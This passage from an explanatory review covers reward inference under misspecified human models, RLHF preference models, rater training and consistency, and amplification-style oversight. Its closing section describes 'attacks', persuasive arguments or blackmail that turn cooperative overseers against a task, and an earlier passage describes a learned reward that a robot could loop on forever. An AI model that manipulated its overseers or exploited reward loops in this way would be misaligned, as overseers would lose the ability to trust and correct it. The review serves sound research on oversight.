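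*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye and she never noticed the cheaper, fuller pack in the same shop. Suppose a robot starts with equal probabilities that she values the flashy pack one unit more than the plain one and that she values it one unit less, and that β is 1. The robot wrongly assumes that she compared the two packs, in which case she would buy the flashy one 73 per cent of the time if she valued it more and 27 per cent of the time if she valued it less. One purchase therefore raises the robot's probability that she prefers flashy packs to 73 per cent, and three purchases raise it to 95 per cent. But a shopper who sees only the flashy pack buys it whichever she would prefer, so more purchases make the robot more confident without providing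 any evidence of her preference.

A robot's wrong model of a person can harm its inferences more than the person's irrationality does. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan tested the two effects separately in *Human irrationality* (2021), using simulated people with various irrationalities. When the robot knew how a person was irrational, the irrationality sometimes hindered its inferences and sometimes helped them. When the robot instead assumed the Boltzmann model, that mistake hurt its inferences far more than any difference between irrationalities did. In one case, a person who could plan only four steps ahead walked to a nearby reward because a more distant one was too far away for her to plan for. The robot concluded that the nearby reward must be about as good as the distant one, or better.

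This suggests that an overseer's strange behaviour causes problems only when the algorithm doesn't expect it. However, the robots that did well were given both the type and the degree of the irrationality, and a real system would have to estimate them.

### Learners that expect a teacher

Some schemes assume that people will go out of their way to be informative. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies what happens when this assumption is wrong. A literal person pursues the reward, while a pedagogic person chooses demonstrations that will tell a robot the most about the reward. The robot can likewise interpret what it sees by assuming that the person is either literal or pedagogic.

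In one example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and must work out from watching a single walk whether they may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person walks on it half the time, while a teaching person always walks on it to show the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is not allowed, both keep to the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is off limits and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes she is a literal person, it becomes two-thirds sure that the grass is off limits, since half of people would take the pavement even if the grass were allowed. If it assumes she is a teacher, it becomes certain. If she was only walking to work and the grass was allowed, the robot is now certain of something false. It cannot recover even if she crosses the grass the next day, because its assumption makes the two walks together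 impossible under either hypothesis. The opposite mistake is milder, since a robot that takes a teacher literally is only two-thirds sure of something it could have known for certain.

Milli and Dragan prove that the same ordering holds in every game in which the person and the robot share a payoff *U*. Write *H* for the person and *R* for the robot, with the subscripts *T* for teaching (or expecting it) and *L* for literal:

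$$U(H_T, R_T) \ge U(H_T, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_T)$$

The first inequality holds because the robot that expects teaching is by definition the best one for a teacher. The middle one holds because someone who adapts to a literal robot does at least as well with it as someone who doesn't. The last holds because the literal robot is by definition the best one for a literal person. So wrongly expecting a teacher is never better than wrongly expecting a literal person.

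The proof only requires that people who try to teach do no worse than if they hadn't tried. But it allows the two mistakes to be equally bad, and it doesn't show how much either one hurts performance. Wrongly assuming that the person was teaching hurt performance only slightly in Hadfield-Menell's cooking game.

Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on data that Ho and others had collected from 60 online participants. Each participant crossed a grid of three-coloured tiles to reach a goal worth ten points. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant two points, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own walk. The others knew that a learner would watch their walk and then play on another grid, and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. These teachers tended to visit more of the safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

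As predicted, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with literal participants than the literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the literal robot when participants were trying to teach, though this difference was not significant. Part of the reason may be that people who are trying to teach don't always do it, since the literal model better described 30 per cent of the would-be teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But 90 per cent would still have beaten the literal robot, so the real participants must also have departed from the model in ways nobody identified.

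Milli and Dragan tried to fix this by giving the robot a better human model, one that blended literal and teaching behaviour. It predicted the participants' moves far better, but the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve. They explain how this can happen with a constructed case that has two possible goals and three possible actions. One action occurs only under the first goal, another only under the second, and the third under both. A model can predict well overall by getting the frequencies of the two unambiguous actions right, but any sensible model would infer the correct goal from those actions anyway. The accuracy of the inference therefore depends on the ambiguous action, and the model that predicts better overall can be worse on that one.

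Of the schemes compared earlier, informative demonstrations are the most vulnerable to this problem. People who go back to simply doing the task will mislead an algorithm designed to learn from deliberate teaching, but an algorithm designed for ordinary behaviour does only slightly worse when people try to teach it. Designers can still ask people to teach, but it seems safer if the algorithm doesn't rely on them doing so.

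### Options the person never had

Freedman and colleagues then simulated several ways a robot could be wrong about a person's options. A simulated person showed the robot a path across a grid with patches of lava, choosing the best path from a limited set. The robot interpreted the path as a choice from a different set. The table shows how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, averaged over 24 trials of each kind.

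| Could the person choose the best path? | The robot's mistake about the options | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out some real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added imaginary ones | −0.04 |
| Yes | Left out some and added others | −0.001 |
| No | Added imaginary ones | 0.228 |
| No | Left out some and added others | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes about the options were too small to change what the robot did. When the person could choose the best path, the kind of mistake the robot made hardly affected the average loss. Adding imaginary options even helped slightly, presumably because the robot treated them as options she had rejected, and she would have rejected them. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is exactly zero if the person would choose the same path from her real options as from the ones the robot assumes, and if each mistake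 is as likely as the one with those two sets swapped.

The average in the last row comes from a few disasters, the worst of which was a loss of 24.7. In one example, the person had only two paths, both long and full of lava, and chose the slightly less bad one. The robot didn't know about the worse path and imagined several better ones. Her path was the longest and had the most lava of those it considered, so it inferred that she liked long walks and lava, when in fact she disliked both. This error can happen only if the robot believes the person made the worst choice available, which requires it to leave out real options as well as add imaginary ones.

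Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err on the side of assuming too many options. This would make the disasters rarer, but it would not help the shopper with the peanuts, whose robot had assumed one option too many. It also would not help in another of their simulations, which they based on a more plausible human bias. The person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because "goal" can suggest "end", and so demonstrated a long path through lava. The robot assumed she could have avoided the lava by never finishing, so it learned badly wrong preferences from her choice.

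Comparisons of clips avoid this problem because the algorithm supplies both options. This is one advantage an unnatural format has over an ordinary scolding.

### How far a small error can carry

No human model will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward function or a disastrous one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one theorem in support of each possibility in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They represent a reward function as a list of numbers, θ, and measure the reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred lists. They measure the error in the human model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability.

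The pessimistic theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any data and any human model, one can describe a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every situation, yet for whom the algorithm's squared error is more than half of the largest possible. This doesn't require unusual data, since every recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. For example, a driver could strongly favour one precise steering angle without her overall behaviour looking any different. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because real habits have no reason to coincide with the actions the algorithm happened to record.

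Their optimistic theorem bounds the average error by a multiple of the divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\right]$$

Here π\* is the person's real behaviour and π̃ is the model of it. If the bound applies, halving the error in the human model halves the worst-case average error in the reward. The bound requires that only one θ fits the person's behaviour best, and that the human model is strongly log-concave, with a constant *c*. Strong log-concavity roughly means that making an option more rewarding never causes people to abandon it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails.

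Even where the conditions hold, the guarantee can be weak. For a person who is more shortsighted than the model assumes, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}$$

where |*A*| is the number of actions, *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward, and the two γ's are the assumed and real discounts. With four actions, rewards of up to 1, an assumed discount of 0.99 and a real one of 0.95, this comes to 640, which is too high to be of much use.

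Their experiments are more encouraging than that figure. In small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the model of the human improved. The same held with data from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. However, the unknown reward in these tasks was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and it is much harder to be catastrophically wrong about that than about what somebody values.

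Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors common models of human behaviour tolerate when data are unlimited. The Boltzmann model does fairly well. An algorithm that uses it learns a reward function with the right optimal behaviour as long as the person, in every situation, takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. If the algorithm must also rank all other behaviour correctly, it can tolerate only a wrong value of β. A model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no errors.

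This theorem is about demonstrations, but its distinction between noise and habit is useful. Carelessness does no lasting harm if a person's most common action is still the right one, but if her habits make the wrong action the most common in some situation, the harm lasts even if more data is collected from her.

The same paper shows that none of the common models is robust to a wrong discount or a wrong belief about how actions affect the world. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that even a nearly correct discount doesn't guarantee a nearly correct result. Skalse and Abate had previously presumed that it would give one. The 2024 paper measures the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all behaviour the same way, 1 means that they rank it in opposite ways, and 0.5 means that they are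 roughly unrelated. If the discount is wrong by any amount, nothing guarantees a distance below 0.5.

An algorithm that gets a person's discount factor slightly wrong can infer the wrong reward function, as in this version of the paper's example with numbers added. A person can go straight to a destination, which is worth 1 to her, or make a two-leg detour, which is worth nothing. She discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.90 per step and goes straight there. The algorithm assumes a factor of 0.89, so it can't tell her real reward function from one in which the detour's first leg is worth −178 and the second 200, because 0.89 × 200 is 178 and the legs cancel out. The algorithm could settle on that second reward function, but at her real discount factor it recommends the detour she turned down, since the second leg is then worth 180 and the whole detour 2.

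A similar problem arises if the person and the algorithm disagree about how the world works. Suppose she thinks a floor is slippery, so that a step to the right has a one-third chance of going straight and a one-third chance of sliding diagonally to each side. A reward of 1 for all three outcomes then looks the same to her as −1 for going straight and 2 for each slide, since both average 1. On a dry floor, where the step always goes straight, the first reward function rewards stepping right and the second penalises it.

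Few people have values in which huge amounts almost cancel, and an algorithm that favours simple reward functions might never consider such values. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their results describe the worst case and that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of them, though the restriction must not exclude the true reward function. They also criticise Hong and colleagues' measure of error, because two reward functions can be very close numerically and still lead to opposite behaviour. The optimistic results seem a fair guide to small tasks with simple goals. For anything as complicated as human values, a guarantee would need assumptions about what people could value, and none of these papers shows how to justify those assumptions.

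### What a comparison compares

When an algorithm learns from comparisons, it has to assume what makes people prefer one clip to another. The most common assumption is that they add up the reward within each clip. Under this summed-reward model, the probability that someone prefers clip A to clip B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_A r - \sum_B r\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how good the decisions were instead. They propose a model based on regret, meaning how much worse off the clip leaves the learner than the best possible behaviour would have. When actions have predictable results,

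$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big(\sum r + V^*(\text{end})\Big), \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big)$$

where *V*\* is the most reward a learner can still earn from a given point.

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and each of those steps carries a penalty of 1. In clip A, the robot takes two steps towards the goal. In clip B, it takes two steps away from the goal over ground where the penalty is only 0.5 per step, but it will have to cross that ground again.

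| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −2 | −1 |
| Best possible reward from the end of the clip | −3 | −6 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−1 − 6) = 2 |

The summed-reward model gives σ(−1), so it predicts that people prefer clip A only 27 per cent of the time. The regret model gives σ(2), or 88 per cent. Most people would surely prefer clip A, since clip B shows a robot going the wrong way, so the regret model's prediction is more accurate.

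Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world, and the regret model predicted them better than the summed-reward model did. The reward functions learned with it also led to behaviour that suited people better. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely when the overseer isn't an expert. For example, a rater who doesn't know where the goal is can't tell that clip B goes the wrong way.

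If people judge by regret, most RLHF algorithms have been misreading their feedback. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox and colleagues investigated why RLHF works anyway. An algorithm that assumes people judge by summed reward would conclude from the 88 per cent that clip A contains two more units of reward than clip B. It might assign 0 to each step towards the goal and −1 to each step away. These numbers are actually advantages. They measure each step against the best possible behaviour, whereas the advantages in MacGlashan and colleagues' account of feedback measure it against what the learner usually does. Knox and colleagues prove that a robot which maximises exact advantages as though they were rewards still behaves optimally. It also learns more easily, because each step's number already includes the consequences.

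However, learned numbers are never exact, and comparing clips of equal length does not determine their zero point. Adding 0.6 to every step changes none of the predicted preferences, but a step forward would then earn 0.6 and a step back would lose 0.4. A robot could go forward and back forever, collecting 0.2 each time, much like the dog that paced between two points in the garden for praise. Knox and colleagues find that the damage from these errors depends on how much reward such loops offer, and that the misreading is not particularly harmful if designers deal with this pitfall.

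The opposite misreading would be worse. Suppose raters did add up rewards, as instructed, but the algorithm treated the sums as advantages and took the step with the highest number. It would keep choosing the lower-penalty ground at −0.5 over the path to the goal at −1.

| What raters judge | Robot plans ahead to maximise the learned numbers | Robot always takes the step with the highest number |
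|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Reaches the goal if the zero point is right | Wanders over the cheap ground |
| Regret | Reaches the goal if the zero point is right | Reaches the goal |

Whether a lapse into habit does harm therefore depends on whether it adds or removes information. The usual form of RLHF in effect requires raters to ignore where a clip is heading. People seem to consider it anyway, and the algorithm still works because their habit adds information about the future that the robot can use. In the grass example, the lapse removed information that the robot depended on.

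Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers commonly train a model to maximise the score of each reply on its own. This makes little sense if the score is a reward, because a reply can also affect the rest of the conversation. If raters take that effect into account when they compare replies, the score is closer to an advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring reply each time is correct. This reassuring explanation depends on raters being able to foresee where a conversation will go.

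*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares summed reward with two other preference models, regret and the change in expected return. The last of these adds the reward in a clip to the improvement in the learner's prospects between the clip's start and end. Summed reward was still the most common model at the time, partly because it is simpler to use, but the paper reports that the other two fit earlier human data better. The next section covers the paper's main subject, training people to fit a chosen model.

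Change in expected return and regret agree when actions have predictable results, as in the example with the two clips, but they can differ when results depend on luck. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, her prospects have improved, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. This matters for schemes that ask overseers to judge decisions and ignore results. Suppose that a risky action gains 0.2 in 95 per cent of clips and loses 100 in the rest, while a safe action always earns 0. Raters who judge by results would prefer the risky clip about 52 per cent of the time, because a catastrophe counts as only one lost comparison, however bad it is. An algorithm that assumed they were judging decisions would infer that the risky action was slightly better, although it loses almost 5 on average.

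## Can people be trained to give the feedback a scheme assumes?

An algorithm that assumes raters add up rewards will misinterpret feedback from raters who judge decisions. Designers can change the assumption or try to get raters to fit it. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, W. Bradley Knox, Serena Booth and Peter Stone tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their reasons are that no model of human preferences fits people exactly, and that even if one did, designers might want raters to follow a different rule that makes learning easier.

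### Showing, teaching and asking

Participants first learned a game in which a delivery van drives around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Either one ended the game. Each move took away one point, or two on brick, while coins added one point and roadblocks subtracted one. Participants then compared pairs of paths, mostly three moves long. Because everyone had learned the same points, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could work out which path each preference model favoured and count how often people chose it.

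In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's summed reward beside it, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but people who saw one measure shifted their choices strongly towards paths that did better on that measure. The experiment is only a proof of concept, because calculating either number requires the reward function, which the algorithm is supposed to learn.

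In the second experiment, ten people learned to calculate a path's "score so far", which is its summed reward. Ten others learned to calculate its "biggest possible final score", which ranks two paths from the same starting point exactly as regret does. Another ten learned no rule. The lessons included a worked example, two rounds of six practice comparisons with corrections, and guidance on what to ignore. People learning summed reward, for example, had to ignore whether the van looked likely to score more later. Everyone then compared 50 pairs of paths. The trained groups also answered a question that named their rule, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the lessons and the new question.

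The third experiment changed only the question, and nine people answered each version. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which points towards summed reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which points towards regret.

Two follow-ups had ten people in each group. In one, people learned a rule in the delivery game and then compared paths in a spaceship game with different points. In the other, the map had tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so a good decision could turn out badly, and regret and change in expected return could disagree. A new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to encourage people to judge by change in expected return.

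The table shows the share of people's choices that fitted the intended model. The last column shows whether the reward function learned from those choices led to near-perfect play more often than one learned from the control group's choices.

| What changed | Intended model | Fit in the control group | Fit after the change | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on display | Summed reward | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
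| Numbers on display | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Summed reward | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Summed reward | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question | Summed reward | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
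| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

Training made people's choices follow summed reward much more closely, but regret only slightly more closely. Untrained people already followed regret more closely than summed reward, so there was less room for improvement. In the spaceship game, regret training had no detectable effect on people's choices, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect was due to fatigue. On seven-point scales, people trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on summed reward (2.4 against 1.2) and rated themselves worse at the calculation (4.6 against 6.0). The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead.

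Changing the question was the weakest intervention. In the ordinary game, only the question meant to encourage people to judge by summed reward had a significant effect in the intended direction. In the game with tunnels, neither question significantly moved people's choices towards its own target, although the question meant to encourage them to judge by change in expected return made their choices fit regret significantly better.

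Better conformity did not always lead to a better reward function. The paper concludes that all the training improved the learned rewards, but in its results, training people in summed reward made the learned rewards worse in the delivery game. The choice of paths seems to be the reason. Comparing paths of equal length can't determine the zero point of a summed-reward function, and the experiment had too few comparisons in which one path reached the destination early. Results improved when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial comparisons of that kind. The same summed-reward algorithm did well with the choices of people who had learned regret, even though it wrongly treated those choices as based on summed reward. The researchers think this may be because such choices already carry information about the future, as in Knox and colleagues' work on mistaking advantages for rewards.

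The significance tests for the training and question experiments compared hundreds of individual choices, but only nine or ten people in each group made them, and one person's choices are not independent of one another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also discarded the data of 19 of the 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the question experiment, because they had done badly on a quiz about the game or had preferred a path that ended at a sheep to one that didn't. In the training experiment, this screening removed nine of the 19 people in the control group but only one of the 11 in the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. A company could screen people this way only on questions to which somebody already knows the answer.

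### Screening and guidelines for paid raters

Developers of language models have long selected their raters. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that OpenAI chose raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, which builds the researchers' judgement into the data. They also observe that many raters earn a fixed amount per example, which rewards cutting corners, and that some knowledge workers had begun using chatbots to do their work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assesses how closely raters' behaviour fits the assumed preference model and uses incentives to encourage a closer fit.

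*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that agreement among raters was 76 per cent for those OpenAI had screened and 63 per cent for Anthropic's. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, instead describes the 63 per cent as agreement between researchers and raters. *TaP* (2025) reports that human raters agreed on almost 80 per cent of 300 samples, while AI raters agreed with one another on more than 90 per cent.

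Two people who flipped coins would agree half the time, so these rates are lower than they sound. If every comparison had a right answer, and raters found it independently and equally often, 76 per cent agreement would mean that each rater was right about 86 per cent of the time. With 63 per cent agreement, each would be right about three-quarters of the time. But raters don't make independent mistakes if they share a bias or follow the same bad instruction, and a company can also raise agreement by hiring people because they agree. In those cases, high agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

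Written guidelines, which can settle what a word means, are the nearest thing in ordinary practice to the lessons in the delivery game. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that "helpful" could mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater could be consistent, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the disagreement.

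Evidence on how well guidelines work is limited. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there had been no public research into how the framing of instructions affects the results. Buyl and others (2025), cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, found that raters have considerable discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and that their judgements often vary. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) read OpenAI's public technical reports and product documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that current disclosure about RLHF is too limited for outsiders to evaluate whose values the systems reflect.

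### Drift, fatigue and inconsistency

Raters may drift from their training over time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift in raters' labels as a common source of error and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that labels shift with the rater's state. The datasets available for analysis typically contain only the prompt, the answers and the choice, so researchers cannot use them to check whether a rater became less careful after three hours.

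Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in two research datasets in which some people had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In one dataset, a person rated an exchange three times in which a user said hello and a chatbot greeted them back, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the other, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. People who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. Demographic, political and psychological traits predicted little of the inconsistency, so screening people by those traits is unlikely to help.

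The less consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. They may be right, but some of the association could come from the scale itself, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 is bound to look consistent. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

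People can give plausible reasons for choices they never made. Wu asked 50 online participants to pick the better of two chatbot answers and justify the choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9 per cent of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. This suggests that when raters are asked to explain their choices, a fluent explanation is poor evidence that they applied the guidelines. It doesn't mean that 91 per cent of the original choices were meaningless, since participants had compared the answers side by side before the swap.

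Checks on the reward model can miss the problem too. When Wu randomly reversed 10 per cent of the labels in a training set, the model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the labels on the closest 30 per cent of comparisons did far more damage than reversing them on the clearest 30 per cent. Tired or confused raters presumably make most of their mistakes on close comparisons, so tests that reverse labels at random may understate the harm those mistakes do.

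### Ratings and rankings

Comparisons avoid the drifting scale that affects scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) gives one intuition for why they work so well, which is that people find it relatively easy to tell a good answer from a bad one. But comparisons and scores don't always measure the same preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) in which people chose one option over another and then gave the rejected option a higher number. They also cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the pattern of answers.

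These findings come from general research on judgement, not from professional raters of AI systems, so they don't show which format suits those raters better. But they make it risky to treat a ranking as a less detailed score, because an algorithm that combines the two could treat an effect of the format as a change in the rater's preferences. Offering "can't tell" as an answer might prevent some arbitrary choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered it but discarded those answers, which lost the information that the options seemed close.

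### Does training change what people report about their values?

A rater who learns a rule may apply it in place of the judgement the designers wanted to learn. Suppose a widow asks a chatbot about her late husband's pension. One answer lists every form she needs, and the other leaves out a minor form but is much kinder. A rater who thinks the second is better, but whose guidelines count only accuracy and completeness, should choose the first. The rater's training has prevented an overseer error but caused information loss, because the rater's view about kindness never reaches the algorithm.

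Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their interventions change only how a person turns their reward function into choices, not the reward function itself. They also consider whether the lessons just taught people the points better. If so, one group's choices should have fitted both preference models best. Instead, each kind of training produced the best fit to its own model. They also argue that choices always depend partly on the interface, so leaving raters untrained doesn't give designers a neutral measurement. They cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

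This is a good answer to the rival explanation, but it can't settle the objection, because the experimenters had assigned the values. Nobody came to the study with convictions about what a coin or a roadblock was worth, so the training had none to distort. The participants' opinions of the rules are more worrying. When asked how often they agreed that the better path was the one their rule favoured, people who had learned summed reward averaged 4.2 out of 7, while those who had learned regret averaged 6.3. People can evidently follow a rule they only half agree with. That did no harm here, since the algorithm was meant to recover the points and not the participants' opinion of the rule, but a chatbot's developers may want to recover that opinion.

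Whether training distorts raters' feedback depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgement, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have authority over how the system behaves. If raters only extend the designers' judgement, training them to follow a rule they dislike doesn't distort their feedback, though the rule may still express the designers' wishes badly. If raters are supposed to have authority, the same training undermines the reason for consulting them.

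Ghafouri and colleagues would add that people sometimes have no settled preference to distort. On unfamiliar or value-laden questions, people often construct a judgement from whatever the question brings to mind. Training might then help create the preference it is meant to elicit. Elicitation can also have lasting effects. Wu cites experiments in which secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.

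We can't tell these possibilities apart by consistency alone, because someone who mechanically applies a rule will also be very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues' other signs of a genuine preference are more useful, especially whether it predicts what the person chooses. To test this directly, researchers could recruit people with real views on some subject, randomly assign them to learn one of two rules, and interpret each group's answers with the model that matches its rule. If training changes only how people express their values, the values inferred from the two groups should be roughly the same, and they should predict what people choose for themselves when something is at stake. If the inferred values depend on which rule people learned, either the training has distorted their reports or the models don't describe the trained raters. Asking the ordinary question again a month later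 could help show whether the training had changed people's minds or only their answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting preferences under several models because each can supply information the others lack. Such a dataset could also be used for this test.

### Time, new tasks and moral questions

Participants in the delivery game compared paths immediately after their lessons. The training study paid $7.50 at an intended rate of $15 an hour, so it should have taken about half an hour. It can't show whether people would still follow the rule the next day or after a thousand comparisons. It is also unclear whether a short test could identify the people who would. Among the ten who learned regret, performance on the last practice round did not predict how closely they followed the rule afterwards, though ten people are too few to rule out a connection.

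The evidence that training carries over to another task comes from one spaceship game. That game was also played on a grid, and participants had just learned how its points worked. In most RLHF for chatbots, people judge single replies, for which the preference models that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied largely coincide. The researchers expect their methods to matter more for systems that make long sequences of decisions, but they haven't tested them on such systems.

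Moral questions would be harder to train for because there is no score to calculate. In the delivery game, a trainer could correct a practice answer by pointing to the arithmetic. But to correct a rater's view on whether a chatbot should help a user deceive a relative, the trainer has to appeal to a guideline or an opinion. If the rater then gives the approved answer, she may understand the question better or may only have learned what the trainer wants to hear.

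## What do overseers lose when they judge only fragments or arguments?

Raters normally see everything they judge, such as a full path across a grid or a complete answer from a chatbot. In amplification, they may see only a fragment, and in debate, they see only what the debaters choose to show.

### How much an overseer may read

Paul Christiano, who developed amplification, has described the overseer's job in ways that suggest two quite different roles. Saunders (2018) calls them high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*.

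A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each task. She can read as much of the material as she has time for, hand parts of the task to assistants, and read what they send back, much like someone managing an office. Her main qualification is that she tries to be helpful. The main doubt is whether hard problems can be split into tasks this short. Saunders asks whether people who don't know a subject could together solve a maths problem from its textbook if each had 15 minutes to look at the book.

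A low-bandwidth overseer can respond only to messages from a fixed, finite set. The limit applies to both the question she receives and her assistants' answers. She can forward longer material to others, but she can't look at it. Christiano feels fairly safe with 10⁸ possible inputs and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and Saunders estimated the message length each limit would allow.

| Kind of message | With 10⁸ possible inputs | With 10³⁰ possible inputs |
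|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any sequence of words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any sequence of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The word limit is higher for typical English because it is predictable, with far fewer plausible ten-word phrases than possible ones. Even so, an overseer at the lower limit could not read most sentences in a newspaper.

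Saunders points out that a low-bandwidth overseer could be replaced by a table that records her answer to every possible input. Anyone who doubts that many copies of a table could do a task together should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. At one answer every 30 seconds, which Christiano counts as about 200,000 a year, one person would need 500 years to fill a table with 10⁸ entries. But people could in principle check every answer in the table before anyone relied on it, which they can't do with an ordinary teacher's answers.

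### Why the overseer should see so little

The restriction defends against what Christiano calls an attack, a sequence of messages that makes a cooperative person stop cooperating. Saunders's examples include a misleading philosophical argument and blackmail. An adversary could plant an attack in the original question, or one could arise by chance among the many messages a large group exchanges. An overseer affected by an attack could then pass it on to the others.

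In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano distinguishes this danger from ordinary unreliability. He imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of his copies could guard against that, because two of them are very unlikely to have the urge at the same time. But if a clever argument could persuade him to sabotage the group's work, it would also persuade every other copy who saw it.

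Christiano's proposed defence is to break each question into simpler ones until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. This requires a measure of simplicity. He imagines picking a question at random by some mixture of harmless strategies, writes μ(*Q*) for the probability of picking question *Q*, and defines its complexity as

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

so that a question he would seldom think of counts as complex. One of his strategies, which he uses half the time, is to pick a random question and then pick one of the sub-questions that come up in answering it. If every question has *N* sub-questions, then for a sub-question *Q*′

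$$\mu(Q') > \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

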